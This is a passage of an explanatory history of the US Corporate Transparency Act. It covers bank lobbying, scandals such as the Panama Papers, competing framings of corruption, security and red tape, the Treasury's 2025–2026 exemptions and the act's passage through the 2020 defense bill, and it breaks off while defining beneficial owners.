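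Funding totals are known only for the wider movement. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Beneficial Ownership Transparency Retrospective Evaluation* (2021) estimates that its members spent $35 million from 2013 to 2020 on work connected with eight campaigns, including the American one. OSF gave $15.3 million of that, the foundation Luminate $9.1 million and Britain's aid department $6.3 million. These figures are rough because many grants covered an organization's general costs, and the funders had to estimate the share that went to ownership disclosure.

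### Were the banks decisive?

Campaigners and their funders credit the banks' support, which the Transparency and Accountability Initiative calls pivotal and Open Ownership calls critical. Both relied heavily on people who had worked on the campaign and had reason to think well of their own strategy. The initiative's evaluators also started from eight successes and worked backwards to their causes. They had no failed campaigns for comparison, so they could not tell whether those had used the same tactics. Of the 19 grant recipients they surveyed, 92 percent called the funding very or somewhat critical, but grant recipients could be expected to tell their funders that. One campaigner was franker and credited "a huge amount of luck."

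There is better evidence that the banks got the subject onto the Senate committee's agenda and influenced the bill's text, and both conclusions are reasonable. The lawyers who noticed how closely the Republican draft followed the Clearing House's report had no stake in the campaign's reputation. Roll Call's account of the Senate hearings relies on congressional staff and lobbyists, who are not neutral either, but its reporter was not writing for the campaign.

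The House vote is the main evidence against crediting the banks with the bill's success. Even if the banks won over every Republican who voted for it, that was only 25 votes, while one senior Republican's opposition seems to have cost the bill dozens. The bill would still have passed, 224 to 198, if all 25 had voted no. Democrats had won control of the House in the 2018 elections, and the committee approved the bill about five months after they took over.

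Party control can't be the whole explanation, though, because Democrats also held both houses of Congress in 2009 and 2010 and the bills did not pass. The secretaries of state, the bar association and the Chamber all opposed disclosure then, and no large business group supported it. By 2019 the secretaries had stopped fighting it and the banks were in favor, so a Democratic majority could pass the bill without defying all of organized business.

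The argument that the banks' support mattered is stronger in the Senate, which Republicans controlled. Four Republicans and four Democrats on the Banking Committee, about a third of its members, backed the bill introduced there in September 2019. But the Republican administration also supported disclosure, and Cotton and others saw it as a way to fight terrorists and hostile states. Nobody can separate the effect of BPI's lobbying from that of the Treasury's.

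International pressure is another possible explanation for why Congress changed its mind. A commentary on JD Supra notes that the Financial Action Task Force urged the United States to act on company ownership in 2006 and still called it a fundamental gap in 2016. Congress had ignored this pressure for ten years, so it can't be the whole explanation. The pressure may have worked indirectly, by helping to push the Treasury into the rule that the banks complained about. The Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, also appeared in 2016, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of that year's events.

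Bank support gave Republican senators a business reason to take up the subject and helped persuade the Chamber. It did not win over the House Republicans, and there is no sign that it would have been enough without Treasury's support and a redesigned bill.

### What the alliance was worth in 2025

When the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting in March 2025, the banks had a chance to defend the register they had asked for. American Banker's *CTA rollback takes away key AML tool for banks* quotes a spokesperson for the American Bankers Association, which had praised the register in 2023. The spokesperson said that banks supported reducing the reporting burden on small businesses, and added that anonymous shell companies remained a widespread problem and were the reason Congress had passed the law.

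The statement came from the bankers' association that had been slow to support disclosure, not from BPI, so it doesn't show that the biggest banks gave up on the register. A 2025 FACT Coalition newsletter sent by Georges included banks among the dozens of organizations that filed comments criticizing the Treasury's rule. Still, the response was mild for an industry that had spent years asking for the register.

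The banks' interests explain much of why they did not defend the register. They had wanted it so that they could question their customers less, but the rule requiring those questions was still in force more than a year after companies began reporting. The banks therefore lost only a future convenience, and defending the register would have put them in conflict with the administration that regulates them and with small businesses that are also their customers.

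The NFIB welcomed the exemption without reservation. Joshua McLeod, its director of federal government relations, asked the Treasury to go further and delete the names that American companies had already filed. He told American Banker that the banks hadn't wanted to collect the information and had helped push the job onto FinCEN.

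## Leaks, scandals and other triggering events

The largest banks endorsed disclosure a few months after the Panama Papers, and accounts of the CTA often give that leak part of the credit for the law. The Associated Press wrote that a string of financial scandals, including the Panama Papers and scandals at FIFA, soccer's governing body, and 1MDB, a Malaysian state development fund, "eventually softened criticism" of the bill. But the bill's progress through Congress mostly doesn't match the dates of these scandals, which weakens the case that they brought about the law.

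### What counts as a triggering event

A triggering event is a sudden, public event that puts a known problem on the political agenda. Political scientists usually say "focusing event", a term from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, the problem stream holds the issues competing for attention, the policy stream holds proposed solutions, and the political stream holds current political conditions, such as the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and for a short time somebody can join the three. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory of organizations in which solutions exist before the problems they are applied to. The ownership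 register was a solution of this kind, since Levin had a bill ready in 2008.

Kingdon thought a problem could gain attention through an indicator, such as a rising crime rate, or through a focusing event. Slow evidence, such as the 2006 GAO report on how little the states asked about companies' owners, works like an indicator. Nobody had to react to that report in any particular week.

Thomas Birkland, who has studied focusing events since the 1990s, defines them more narrowly than Kingdon, whose definition included powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) counts only rare, harmful events that happen at a definite time and place, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same moment. He looks for their effects over the following two years, though he allows that some take longer.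 He also concedes that nobody can say how much an event focused attention until afterwards, so the theory is better at explaining than at predicting.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland concluded that outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less effect because it did no visible damage and the industry could argue that the plant's backup systems had worked.

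A document leak is more like Three Mile Island. The wrongdoing in the files is usually years old, and there is seldom anything to photograph. Leaks fit Kingdon's "powerful symbol" better than Birkland's definition, but Kingdon thought symbols had less influence, writing that they reinforce something already under way and are not "a prime mover in agenda setting."

### From Crimea to the Panama Papers

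Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, and the United States responded with sanctions on Russian officials and businessmen. The annexation made hidden ownership matter more, although it revealed nothing about American companies. A bank can freeze a sanctioned person's assets only if it knows which companies belong to that person. If Harbor Lane LLC secretly belonged to a sanctioned official instead of Reed, it could keep using its account until somebody found out.

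The Transparency and Accountability Initiative lists the annexation of Crimea and the 2008 financial crisis among the events that raised awareness of corporate secrecy, but it doesn't name anything Congress did as a result. The 2013 ownership bills stayed in committee, and the next ones came almost two years after the annexation.

Global Witness, an anti-corruption group based in London, created the next event by sending an investigator with a hidden camera to 13 New York law firms. The investigator posed as the adviser to an African minister of mines who had supposedly collected millions from companies seeking mining rights. The minister wanted to buy a Manhattan brownstone, and perhaps a jet and a yacht, without his name on any of them. According to Global Witness' *Lowering the Bar* (2016), lawyers at 12 of the firms suggested anonymous companies or trusts, and the lawyer at the other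 firm threw the investigator out. Lawyers at 11 firms recommended American companies or trusts, and one lawyer suggested owning the house through an LLC with a meaningless name.

These were first meetings, and none of the firms took the minister on as a client. Most of the lawyers asked about where the money came from, and those who made suggestions said they would need to check further. The film's most prominent subject, James Silkenat, was president of the American Bar Association when it was filmed. He and a colleague said they would need to be sure that no crime had been committed. Global Witness wrote that he did not belong in the same category as the others it named. The film is good evidence that layered companies were ordinary legal advice, but much weaker evidence that these lawyers would have laundered the money.

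Specialists already knew that this was a problem. Global Witness cited a World Bank survey of more than 200 big corruption cases, which found that corrupt officials formed companies in the United States more often than anywhere else. The film showed a television audience the people involved. *60 Minutes* broadcast it at the end of January 2016, some 19 months after Global Witness had come to New York, according to CBS News.

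Days later, Carolyn Maloney and Peter King reintroduced their bill in the House, and Sheldon Whitehouse and Dianne Feinstein introduced it in the Senate. Global Witness' *New York law enforcement joins call for Congress to end abuse* (2016) describes a press conference that March at which the Manhattan district attorney and a former president of the FBI Agents Association supported Maloney. Global Witness' *Undercover in New York*, a web page on the film, presents the bill as a result of the investigation. But Maloney had been introducing versions of it since 2010, so the broadcast probably affected when the sponsors introduced the bill more than whether they did. No committee voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended less than a year later.

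The Panama Papers appeared in April 2016. They came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) coordinated the reporting. In ICIJ's *Advocates celebrate major US anti-money laundering victory* (2020), Lakshmi Kumar of the campaign group Global Financial Integrity recalled "a huge flurry of interest" as people realized that corrupt officials, money launderers and other criminals all relied on anonymous companies.

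In Washington, the executive branch responded first. In May 2016 the Treasury issued its rule on bank customers, and the Obama administration sent Congress a draft law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury. Nobody had introduced the draft by December 1, as two senior Justice Department officials noted that day on the department's blog (Caldwell and McCord 2016). The Maloney bill was already pending, which may have made a second one seem unnecessary. But if the leak had put Congress under much pressure, some member would probably have wanted to sponsor the president's version.

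Congress may also have found it easy to treat the papers as a story about other countries. They were named after Panama, although ICIJ stressed that Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the world's leading places to form an anonymous company. David Weber, a former Treasury investigator who reviewed the papers before publication, told the Associated Press that corrupt foreign officials hadn't needed Swiss bank accounts: "They were right here."

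Birkland's work on school shootings helps explain why the Panama Papers led to a bank rule instead of a register. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, people blamed guns, video games, bad parenting and underfunded schools. Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were within its power. Similarly, the Treasury in 2016 could finish the bank rule alone but needed Congress for a register. The rule then gave banks a reason to lobby for the register, which is the most plausible way the leak contributed to the CTA. The link is weak, though, because FinCEN had already proposed the rule in 2014, so the leak at most sped it up.

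### A warning repeated after ten years

The Financial Action Task Force published its review of the United States on December 1, 2016. It rated how well American measures worked in eleven areas, four of them as "high" and four as "substantial". The only "low" rating was for keeping criminals from misusing companies. The review, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), also rated the country non-compliant with the standard on company ownership, one of four such ratings among forty standards.

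FATF's summary, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016), added that the gap made it harder for banks to identify the assets of people under sanctions over terrorism and weapons programs. The reviewers finished their visit in early February, two months before the Panama Papers, so the leak can't have prompted it.

The review was more an indicator of a long-standing problem than a triggering event. The Task Force had found much the same fault in 2006, and the International Monetary Fund (2016) complained that the United States had still not fixed it. Critics and defenders of the existing system could each find something in the review to quote. FACT Coalition's *Global Task Force Slams U.S. on Anonymous Shell Companies* (2016) put the failure in its headline, while Caldwell and McCord's headline began with American leadership.

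Congress did a little more after the review than after the leak. Maloney introduced a new bill in June 2017, and the Senate Banking Committee held hearings thirteen months after the review. But congressional staff said the banks' proposals had prompted the hearings, and no committee approved a bill. The Task Force improved the country's rating on company ownership in its report *United States* (2024), after companies had begun reporting.

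### The leak that came after the votes

The timing of the FinCEN Files makes them look at first like the trigger for the CTA. In September 2020, ICIJ, BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organizations began publishing stories based on leaked suspicious activity reports, which banks send to FinCEN. The stories described banks that kept profiting from money they had reported as suspicious. In December, the House passed the defense bill containing the CTA by 355 to 78, and the Senate passed it by 84 to 13. Congress overrode President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021.

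By September, however, most of the legislative work was done. The House had passed the CTA on its own in October 2019, and the Chamber of Commerce had endorsed putting disclosure in the defense bill in June 2020. In August the NFIB was already trying to get it removed. The files were also mainly about a different problem. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, credited them with exposing weak enforcement against banks that kept breaking the law, which a register of company owners does not address. Advocates told ICIJ that earlier bipartisan bills had been instrumental in winning the support needed to attach the reforms to the defense bill. ICIJ had an incentive to credit its own reporting, so this account is somewhat more credible for giving so much of the credit to others.

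### Did any event set the date?

If Birkland's two-year window is a fair test, at least one triggering event should fall in the two years before June 2019, when a committee first approved an ownership bill.

| Event | Date | Time to the first committee approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annexation of Crimea | March 2014 | 5 years 3 months |
| Global Witness film | January 2016 | 3 years 4 months |
| Panama Papers | April 2016 | 3 years 2 months |
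| Task Force review | December 2016 | 2 years 6 months |
| FinCEN Files | September 2020 | Published 1 year 3 months after it |

None does. The gap from the Panama Papers to the law itself was longer still, nearly five years.

Kingdon's streams offer an explanation. In 2016 there was plenty of evidence of a problem, but the bills then pending would still have made the states collect the names, which the secretaries of state opposed. The Obama administration's draft would have given the job to the Treasury, but it still had no sponsor that December, and Pearce and Luetkemeyer didn't offer a bill putting FinCEN in charge until 2018. The politics were also unfavorable until Democrats won the House in November 2018. The leaks and the film added only to the problem stream, which was already full. This account is persuasive but hard to disprove, because a researcher who knows that a law passed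 can nearly always find three streams that met beforehand. Birkland makes a more testable claim, that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but can't create a policy without ideas and interests already in place.

The best argument that the events mattered is that their effects accumulated. Kingdon noticed that the transportation experts he interviewed mentioned air crashes only in 1979, soon after two disasters had happened close together. There was a similar cluster in 2016, with the film in January, the leak in April and the review in December. The *New York Times* had also published a series in 2015 on the secret owners of expensive Manhattan apartments. It seems likely that politicians who had ignored one story found it harder to ignore four, but there is no way to measure this. The bank rule and the 2018 election would probably have happened anyway.

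### Passing a law while few people watched

Congress finally passed the Corporate Transparency Act during the pandemic, while the president was disputing an election he had lost. Global Anticorruption Blog's *A Few Thoughts on the Passage of the U.S. Corporate Transparency Act* (2021) noted that both stories had overshadowed it in the mainstream press. This fits poorly with the view that business loses when the public pays attention and wins otherwise.

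The political scientist Pepper Culpepper is the best-known advocate of that view. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted in all four. His main finding, in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much the average voter cares about an issue compared with other issues.

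Culpepper uses "quiet politics" to describe politics on issues that matter little to most voters. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that managers win on these issues because they can lobby well and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Managers also often sit on the committees that write the rules. In 1997 a Dutch committee led by a former chief executive, with no union members, made forty recommendations on how companies should govern themselves, which companies mostly ignored. Culpepper didn't count this as a failure for the managers, whose priority had been to keep their takeover defenses.

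Press coverage alone does not explain how the ownership bills fared. They did not do best in 2016, when the press was full of stories about shell companies, or worst in 2020. In 2016, offshore companies had to compete with a presidential election for voters' attention, and a few weeks of headlines may have changed very little about what voters asked of Congress.

The bigger problem with the simple reading is that it treats business as one side. By 2020, the largest banks and the Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, while the NFIB's small firms opposed it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argued that larger and smaller companies increasingly want different things, and that quiet institutions routinely settle disputes between them. He also accepted other scholars' evidence that Danish unions benefit from quiet politics. The CTA fits this version of the theory. Large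 firms got a law that exempted most of them, the campaigners got a register, and the small firms that disliked both had no public outcry to help them. Because few voters knew about the law, it also had few defenders when the Treasury began to undo it.

### Examples and allies

The events still helped the campaign. ICIJ says that American lawmakers repeatedly cited its investigations when they proposed reforms, and a senator explaining a bill about company paperwork needs an example that people have heard of. The film also gave Maloney an occasion for a press conference. The district attorney and the former FBI official who joined her came from professions that FACT was trying to mobilize. In April 2016, according to Global Witness, religious leaders, small business owners and people from law enforcement were due in Washington from more than 25 states to lobby for a bill.

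The film may also have weakened the American Bar Association's opposition, though the evidence is thin. A reader commenting on the Global Anticorruption Blog's post asked whether the film explained why the association had gone quiet. The post's author, who hadn't mentioned the film, suggested that lawyers' public criticism had embarrassed the association, and that the sponsors had removed what it most disliked, the duty to report suspicious clients. The last public statement of opposition he could find was from October 2019, almost four years after the broadcast.

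## Corruption, national security or red tape: how each side described the issue

The scandals of 2016 gave campaigners examples, but the same example can support several different bills. In the case of Reed, the invented official who hid a house behind three companies, a tax campaigner would point to the $2 million on which he presumably paid no tax, an anti-corruption group to the bribes, and a sheriff to the months that the companies added to the investigation. If an Iranian bank owned the house, the issue would be national security.

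Framing a measure means choosing which problem to present it as solving, and so whom it concerns. An argument offers a reason to accept a claim, such as that a form takes ten minutes or that it takes three hours, and the evidence may or may not support it. A frame affects which claims people bother to argue about, even if nobody lies. Someone who thinks a bill is about paperwork will want to know how long the form takes, while someone who thinks it is about Iran will hardly ask.

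A frame also attracts particular allies, who want particular terms. The pairings below are loose, and real campaigns mix them.

| If the bill is about | It tends to attract | The register it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax justice | Campaigners against tax havens | One that tax officials can search |
| Corruption | Anti-corruption groups and journalists | A public one |
| Crime | Police and prosecutors | A confidential one covering all companies |
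| Foreign adversaries | Senators and institutes concerned with defense | A confidential one that focuses on foreigners |
| Red tape | Small-business groups | None, or one with wide exemptions |

A public register may make more sense when the concern is corruption, because a corrupt minister's own police may not investigate, so reporters and citizens need to be able to look up who owns a company. When the concern is money laundering, the main users are investigators, and a closed register may be enough.

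### From corrupt ministers to terrorists

Crime and security were part of the case against anonymous companies from the beginning. Carl Levin's 2009 bill was called the Incorporation Transparency and Law Enforcement Assistance Act, and a Manhattan prosecutor testified for it. At the start of 2016, the campaign's best-known story was the Global Witness film about an African minister who wanted a Manhattan brownstone, but the emphasis changed after that year.

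In June 2019 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Mark Warner and Doug Jones, published a draft of the ILLICIT CASH Act. Cotton's office presented it as a measure against "terrorists, drug and human traffickers, and other criminals." Cotton said the country should make it as hard as possible for criminals and terrorists to pay for "their evil deeds." The announcement included nothing about tax evasion, and its only reference to foreign corruption was the word "kleptocrats" in a list of people who had used American shell companies.

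Government witnesses had used similar language at a Senate Banking Committee hearing a month earlier, according to the transcript, *Combating Illicit Financing by Anonymous Shell Companies* (2020). FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, began with national security and mentioned an arms dealer who sold to terrorists. He also mentioned a Venezuelan treasurer who took more than $1 billion in bribes, but he treated corruption as one of many dangers to Americans. A Democratic senator asked the witnesses from FinCEN, the FBI and a bank regulator whether collecting owners' names was an investment in national security, and all three agreed.

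Campaigners also changed how they described the issue. Speaking for the FACT Coalition in 2019, Gary Kalman first mentioned "rogue actors" who evaded sanctions and financed terrorists, then traffickers and drug cartels, and only then corrupt foreign officials. Global Witness stayed closer to its earlier focus on corruption, welcoming the same Senate bill because anonymous companies "allow corrupt and criminal activity to flourish."

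Open Ownership considers the American focus on national security unusual because fighting corruption and improving conditions for business have driven reform elsewhere. It attributes this partly to government audits showing that a lack of information about suppliers caused problems in defense purchasing.

The national security argument gave conservatives a reason to support a new federal duty on business. Four Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee sponsored the final version of Cotton's bill, and Cotton confronted the NFIB's witness at a hearing, which few Republicans would have done over tax havens. The argument also gave the police organizations a natural role in the campaign.

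The framing also affected the act's terms. The act requires a database that is "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A register closed to the public can meet that standard, although banks and small businesses had their own reasons for wanting it closed. The Republican sponsors had also accepted part of their opponents' framing. Cotton promised to help the police "without burdening legitimate businesses", and the act tells the Treasury to minimize the burden on companies that report.

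### When the threat is foreign

On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the act against Americans and American companies. Its reason, quoted in Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*, was to support "hard-working American taxpayers and small businesses." The interim rule followed later that month.

In FinCEN's rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the Treasury described most American small businesses as legitimate and their owners as hard-working taxpayers. It said foreign companies presented "heightened national security and illicit finance risks" and would still have to report. Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) estimated that this left fewer than 12,000 companies reporting a year,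 compared with about 32 million under the original rule.

The act used security language in its test for exemptions. The Treasury secretary may exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to security and police agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made both findings in the act's own words, and the other two agreed. But FinCEN acknowledged that exempting American companies could create illicit finance risks, and that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information.

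The Treasury was more apologetic in its final rule of August 2026. According to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026), it admitted it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden" and called the original coverage "in retrospect, an unnecessarily broad approach." The Treasury's announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026), quoted Bessent saying that the rule would cut red tape "without compromising our national security." His statement left out the risk that the department had weighed against the burden in 2025.

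A register of foreign companies can miss foreign threats, because a "foreign company" here means one formed under foreign law, whoever owns it. A Delaware company that belongs entirely to a foreign government counts as American. *Keep the Door Closed to Anonymous Shell Companies* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute, made this its main objection. Its examples included a leader of the Los Zetas cartel who laundered money through American shell companies by buying racehorses, and the Sinaloa cartel's shell companies in Wyoming.

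Reed's three companies show how little the narrower register would catch. Harbor Lane and Quill are both Delaware companies, so they are exempt. Tarn is foreign, but it has to report only if it registers to do business in an American state, which a company that merely owns a share of a Delaware LLC normally doesn't need to do. Even if Tarn did register, it would not have to name Reed, who is American. A sanctioned Russian in Reed's place could keep the first two companies out of the register just as easily, and Bank Melli could keep out the New York shells it used to hide its ownership of a skyscraper.

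CREW (2025), a government-ethics watchdog, asked how the authorities could know that an American company wasn't a front for a foreign interest without collecting its owners' names. The Treasury could require reports only from American companies with foreign owners. But an investigator who found no report from Harbor Lane couldn't tell whether it had no foreign owners or had ignored the rule. Removing that doubt would require every company to file something, which is the burden the Treasury wanted to end.

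Both sides quoted the same sentence from FinCEN. In 2021, when FinCEN was proposing to cover American companies, it warned that corrupt foreign officials, sanctions evaders and drug traffickers were exploiting the gap in American reporting rules to "park their ill-gotten gains" in a stable country. FinCEN quoted that sentence in 2025 to explain why foreign companies were dangerous, and two months later FDD quoted it to argue that American companies should report.

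FinCEN's other evidence has a similar weakness. It cited a Financial Action Task Force study in which most cases with shell companies included a company in a foreign jurisdiction. That describes many chains like Reed's, with a foreign company at the top and American companies underneath. But foreign companies would have to report only if they were registered to do business in the United States, and the study doesn't show that the ones in those chains were.

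Earlier U.S. rules had also treated foreign and American companies differently. Open Ownership notes that after the September 11 attacks, the USA PATRIOT Act made banks collect ownership information from foreign companies opening accounts. FinCEN did not extend this requirement to American companies until 2016.

The supporters never said that the danger was only foreign. At the 2019 hearing, Steven D'Antuono of the FBI described a Texas man accused of using 116 shell companies in a $98 million fraud. Open Ownership (2025) told the Treasury that in twenty years of debate, Congress had never seriously considered a general exemption for domestic companies. An administration determined to cut regulation might have gutted the register however its supporters had described it. But if Congress had passed the act mainly to catch domestic fraud or tax evasion, exempting American companies would have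 looked like repeal. Because the law was known for its role in national security, the Treasury could present the exemption as a way to target it better.

### Paperwork, privacy and overreach

Opponents had the most success when they described the issue as a burden on small business. Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, said at the 2019 hearing that the overwhelming majority of shell companies were legal and proper. Even Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman, who wanted a law, told the committee to keep the burden on honest owners in mind.

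The fullest version of this case came from Dieterle (2025), a legal fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, in a letter to the Treasury supporting the exemption. He pointed out that many laws excuse small firms from rules that apply to large ones, while this act did the reverse. A family farm might have separate LLCs for its eggs, honey, crops and maple syrup, and each would have to file. In a December 2023 survey by the NFIB, more than 80 percent of small business owners did not know about the reporting requirement. By early November 2024, less than two months before the deadline, about a fifth of the companies required to report had done so.

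In *Five Myths about the Corporate Transparency Act*, Sibley, a conservative supporter of the law at the Hudson Institute, responded to the complaint about red tape. He estimated that the form took most owners about ten minutes and noted that it was free. It asked for a name, an address, an identification number and a picture of the identity document. He said the act excluded larger firms because the authorities could usually find their owners through other filings, and because firms with many employees don't look like shells. He also cited a poll in which more than two-thirds of the owners who had registered found it easy.

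That poll left out everyone who had given up or never heard of the law. Sibley was also too generous in claiming that most owners could file once and forget it, because an owner who moved house had to update the report. And the ten minutes covers only filling in the form, once the owner knows whom to list. Dieterle argued that a pop-up bar's liquor supplier might count as a beneficial owner, since the supplier influences what the bar sells. This is a strained reading, as a bar can change its supplier. But FinCEN's definition ended with "any other form of substantial control", and a cautious owner might pay a lawyer to interpret that. On balance, the objection is a better argument for a clearer definition, more publicity and a longer deadline than for exempting companies whose owners had already filed.

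Opponents also described the law as a threat to privacy. The S Corporation Association, which lobbies for private companies whose profits are taxed through their owners, called it an "unprecedented information grab." Some people also have honest reasons to own property through an anonymous company. Someone with a violent former partner, for example, may put a house in an LLC's name so that the address can't be traced.

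Supporters replied that the register was closed to the public. Sibley noted that local police needed a court order, that the system recorded every search, and that improper access could bring up to ten years in prison. In August 2026, when the S Corporation Association attacked a health care bill that would publish the names and addresses of hospitals' and insurers' owners, it itself acknowledged that the Corporate Transparency Act had at least kept such information in a restricted database. The privacy objection is much stronger against public registers, and the European Union's highest court accepted a version of it in 2022.

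A closed database can still leak. Sibley answered that hackers would not find anyone's finances in it, and that governments already kept the same details in less secure places. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone hiding from a former partner, who needs their address kept secret. The FinCEN Files, which campaigners had welcomed in 2020, were leaked confidential reports filed with the same bureau that would hold the register.

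The third complaint was that the law overreached against law-abiding citizens. Members of Congress who shared this view named their repeal bill the Repealing Big Brother Overreach Act. Dieterle argued that the law applied to companies whether or not they did any business. He overstated this, since the act exempted some inactive companies, but it did apply widely. He also thought the government's constitutional powers over foreign affairs and national security might justify a reporting duty on foreign companies more convincingly than one on American companies, the same distinction the Treasury made.

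Toomey argued that honest people would fill in the form and criminals would lie on it. He doubted that the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo would list himself as "Narco Kingpin." Blanco replied, "Let them come in and lie." He said the drug lord would send a nominee, and FinCEN would then have the nominee's name, address and driver's license. If the company had told its bank something different, the mismatch would be another clue. Toomey objected that at first nothing would show that the report was false, and Blanco conceded that investigators would need another source to find that out. The register would therefore help more with cases already open than with finding new ones.

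Sibley, who defended the law, also reassured honest owners that filing would clear them of suspicion. This is close to what people worried about overreach object to, because they don't think innocent people should have to clear themselves. The penalties made the requirement seem worse to them. Dieterle put these at more than $600 a day and up to two years in prison. Sibley overstated the prison term as five years, though he was right that only willful violations were crimes.

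### How much the wording mattered

Researchers can't isolate the effect of framing because the bill and the politics around it also changed while supporters were talking more about terrorists. Between 2016 and 2020, banks joined the supporters, the job of collecting ownership information moved from the states to FinCEN, the definition of an owner became simpler, and Democrats won the House.

Some results count against a strong effect of framing. Levin was already presenting his bill as help for the police in 2009, and no committee approved it. When the House voted in October 2019, the security case was familiar and the Treasury supported disclosure, but only 25 Republicans voted yes. The final attempt was tailored most closely to its audience. Sibley recommended the register as a tool against Mexican cartels and tariff evasion, two of President Trump's priorities. In August 2026 the FACT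 Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections* followed its headline with a line about "Fentanyl Pushers, Human Traffickers, Fraudsters, and Tax Cheats." Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S., quoted in Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, also contrasted the exemption with the administration's campaign against fentanyl. The Treasury still made the exemption permanent.

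The rival polls of small business owners are the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of wording. The NFIB asked about filing paperwork, while the big banks' lobby asked about giving personal information. The wording probably explains part of the gap between their results, but the two groups surveyed different people, so nobody can say how much.

The better evidence that the security frame mattered is who defended the law after 2025. The American Bankers Association, which had wanted the register for its members' convenience, responded mildly to the exemption. FDD and Sibley argued against narrowing the law, and the FACT Coalition quoted an adviser to CPAC, the conservative political conference, who said the Treasury's rule was crippling the police. It is harder to know whether the security frame was why they supported the law, since they already worked on sanctions, cartels and policing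 and might have supported the register under any description.

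## The defense bill and the compromises that passed the law

The national security argument also gave supporters a reason to put a measure about company paperwork into a defense bill, as Global Anticorruption Blog noted soon after the law passed. Congress authorizes military pay and programs each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, and by 2020 it had done so 59 years in a row. Lobbyists call this a must-pass bill because Congress is nearly certain to enact it. Members whose bills have stalled try to attach them to it, as some Republicans later tried to do with a measure to override state AI laws.

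Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2020) that the defense bill was "the only bill that actually makes it through the process," so people who had worked on an issue for years were desperate to get it included. The bill is also hard to vote against. Liz Cheney, a Republican leader, warned in the same debate that more than 250,000 military families would lose hazardous duty pay if it failed.

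### How the act got into the defense bill

At the start of 2020, supporters still hoped to pass the law in the ordinary way. Eight members of the Senate Banking Committee had sponsored a bill. Aides to its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, were working on a version together and hoped for a committee vote in the spring. Then the pandemic took priority. By June, when the Chamber of Commerce endorsed the legislation, the odds of a Senate vote on it were "vanishingly small," according to Roll Call.

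Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, and Carolyn Maloney persuaded the Armed Services Committee to attach the Corporate Transparency Act to the House's defense bill. The House had already passed the act as a separate bill in 2019, and it approved the amendment on July 21. Crapo and Brown tried to add their own bill to the Senate's defense bill, but by then hundreds of other bills were competing for space, and the Senate's version included nothing about company ownership.

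The measure could still become law, because the two chambers can settle their differences in a conference, where members from both negotiate a single text. The negotiators can agree to keep a measure that only one chamber has passed. Each chamber then votes on the text as a whole and can't amend it.

The lead negotiators on this part of the bill were Crapo, Brown, Waters and Patrick McHenry, the House Republican who had organized votes against the act in 2019. Only McHenry still needed persuading. Aides met several times a week by video and conference call, and the talks took about four months.

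The negotiators argued mainly about two things. McHenry wanted police at every level to get a federal judge's permission before searching the register. Democrats thought this would swamp the federal courts and shut out local police, and he eventually settled for language close to the Senate's, under which state and local police would go to a state or local court. He also wanted the Treasury to "rescind and replace" its rule on bank customers, where the draft only told it to "revise" the rule. He got his wording, but the Treasury's lawyers then objected to it, and for a weekend the deal looked likely to collapse before they said they could accept it.

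Lawmakers announced an agreement in November, according to Pasquali, in *US AML Reform Nears Congressional Approval*, and the final text appeared on December 3. The House passed it on December 8 and the Senate on December 11. Flook (2020), in *'Long Overdue' Anonymous Shell Company Reforms Move Forward*, gives the votes as 335 to 78 and 84 to 13. (ICIJ's figure of 355 votes in the House was a slip.)

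President Trump vetoed the bill because it would rename military bases that honored Confederate officers and would not change the law that protects social media companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. His administration supported requiring companies to disclose their owners. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The House voted to override in late December and the Senate on January 1, 2021, the first time Congress had overridden one of Trump's vetoes.

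### What the act required

The Corporate Transparency Act took up about twenty pages of the defense bill. It covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. It did not cover many trusts, because they are created without a state filing.

A covered company had to report every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who met either of two tests, directly or through other companies:

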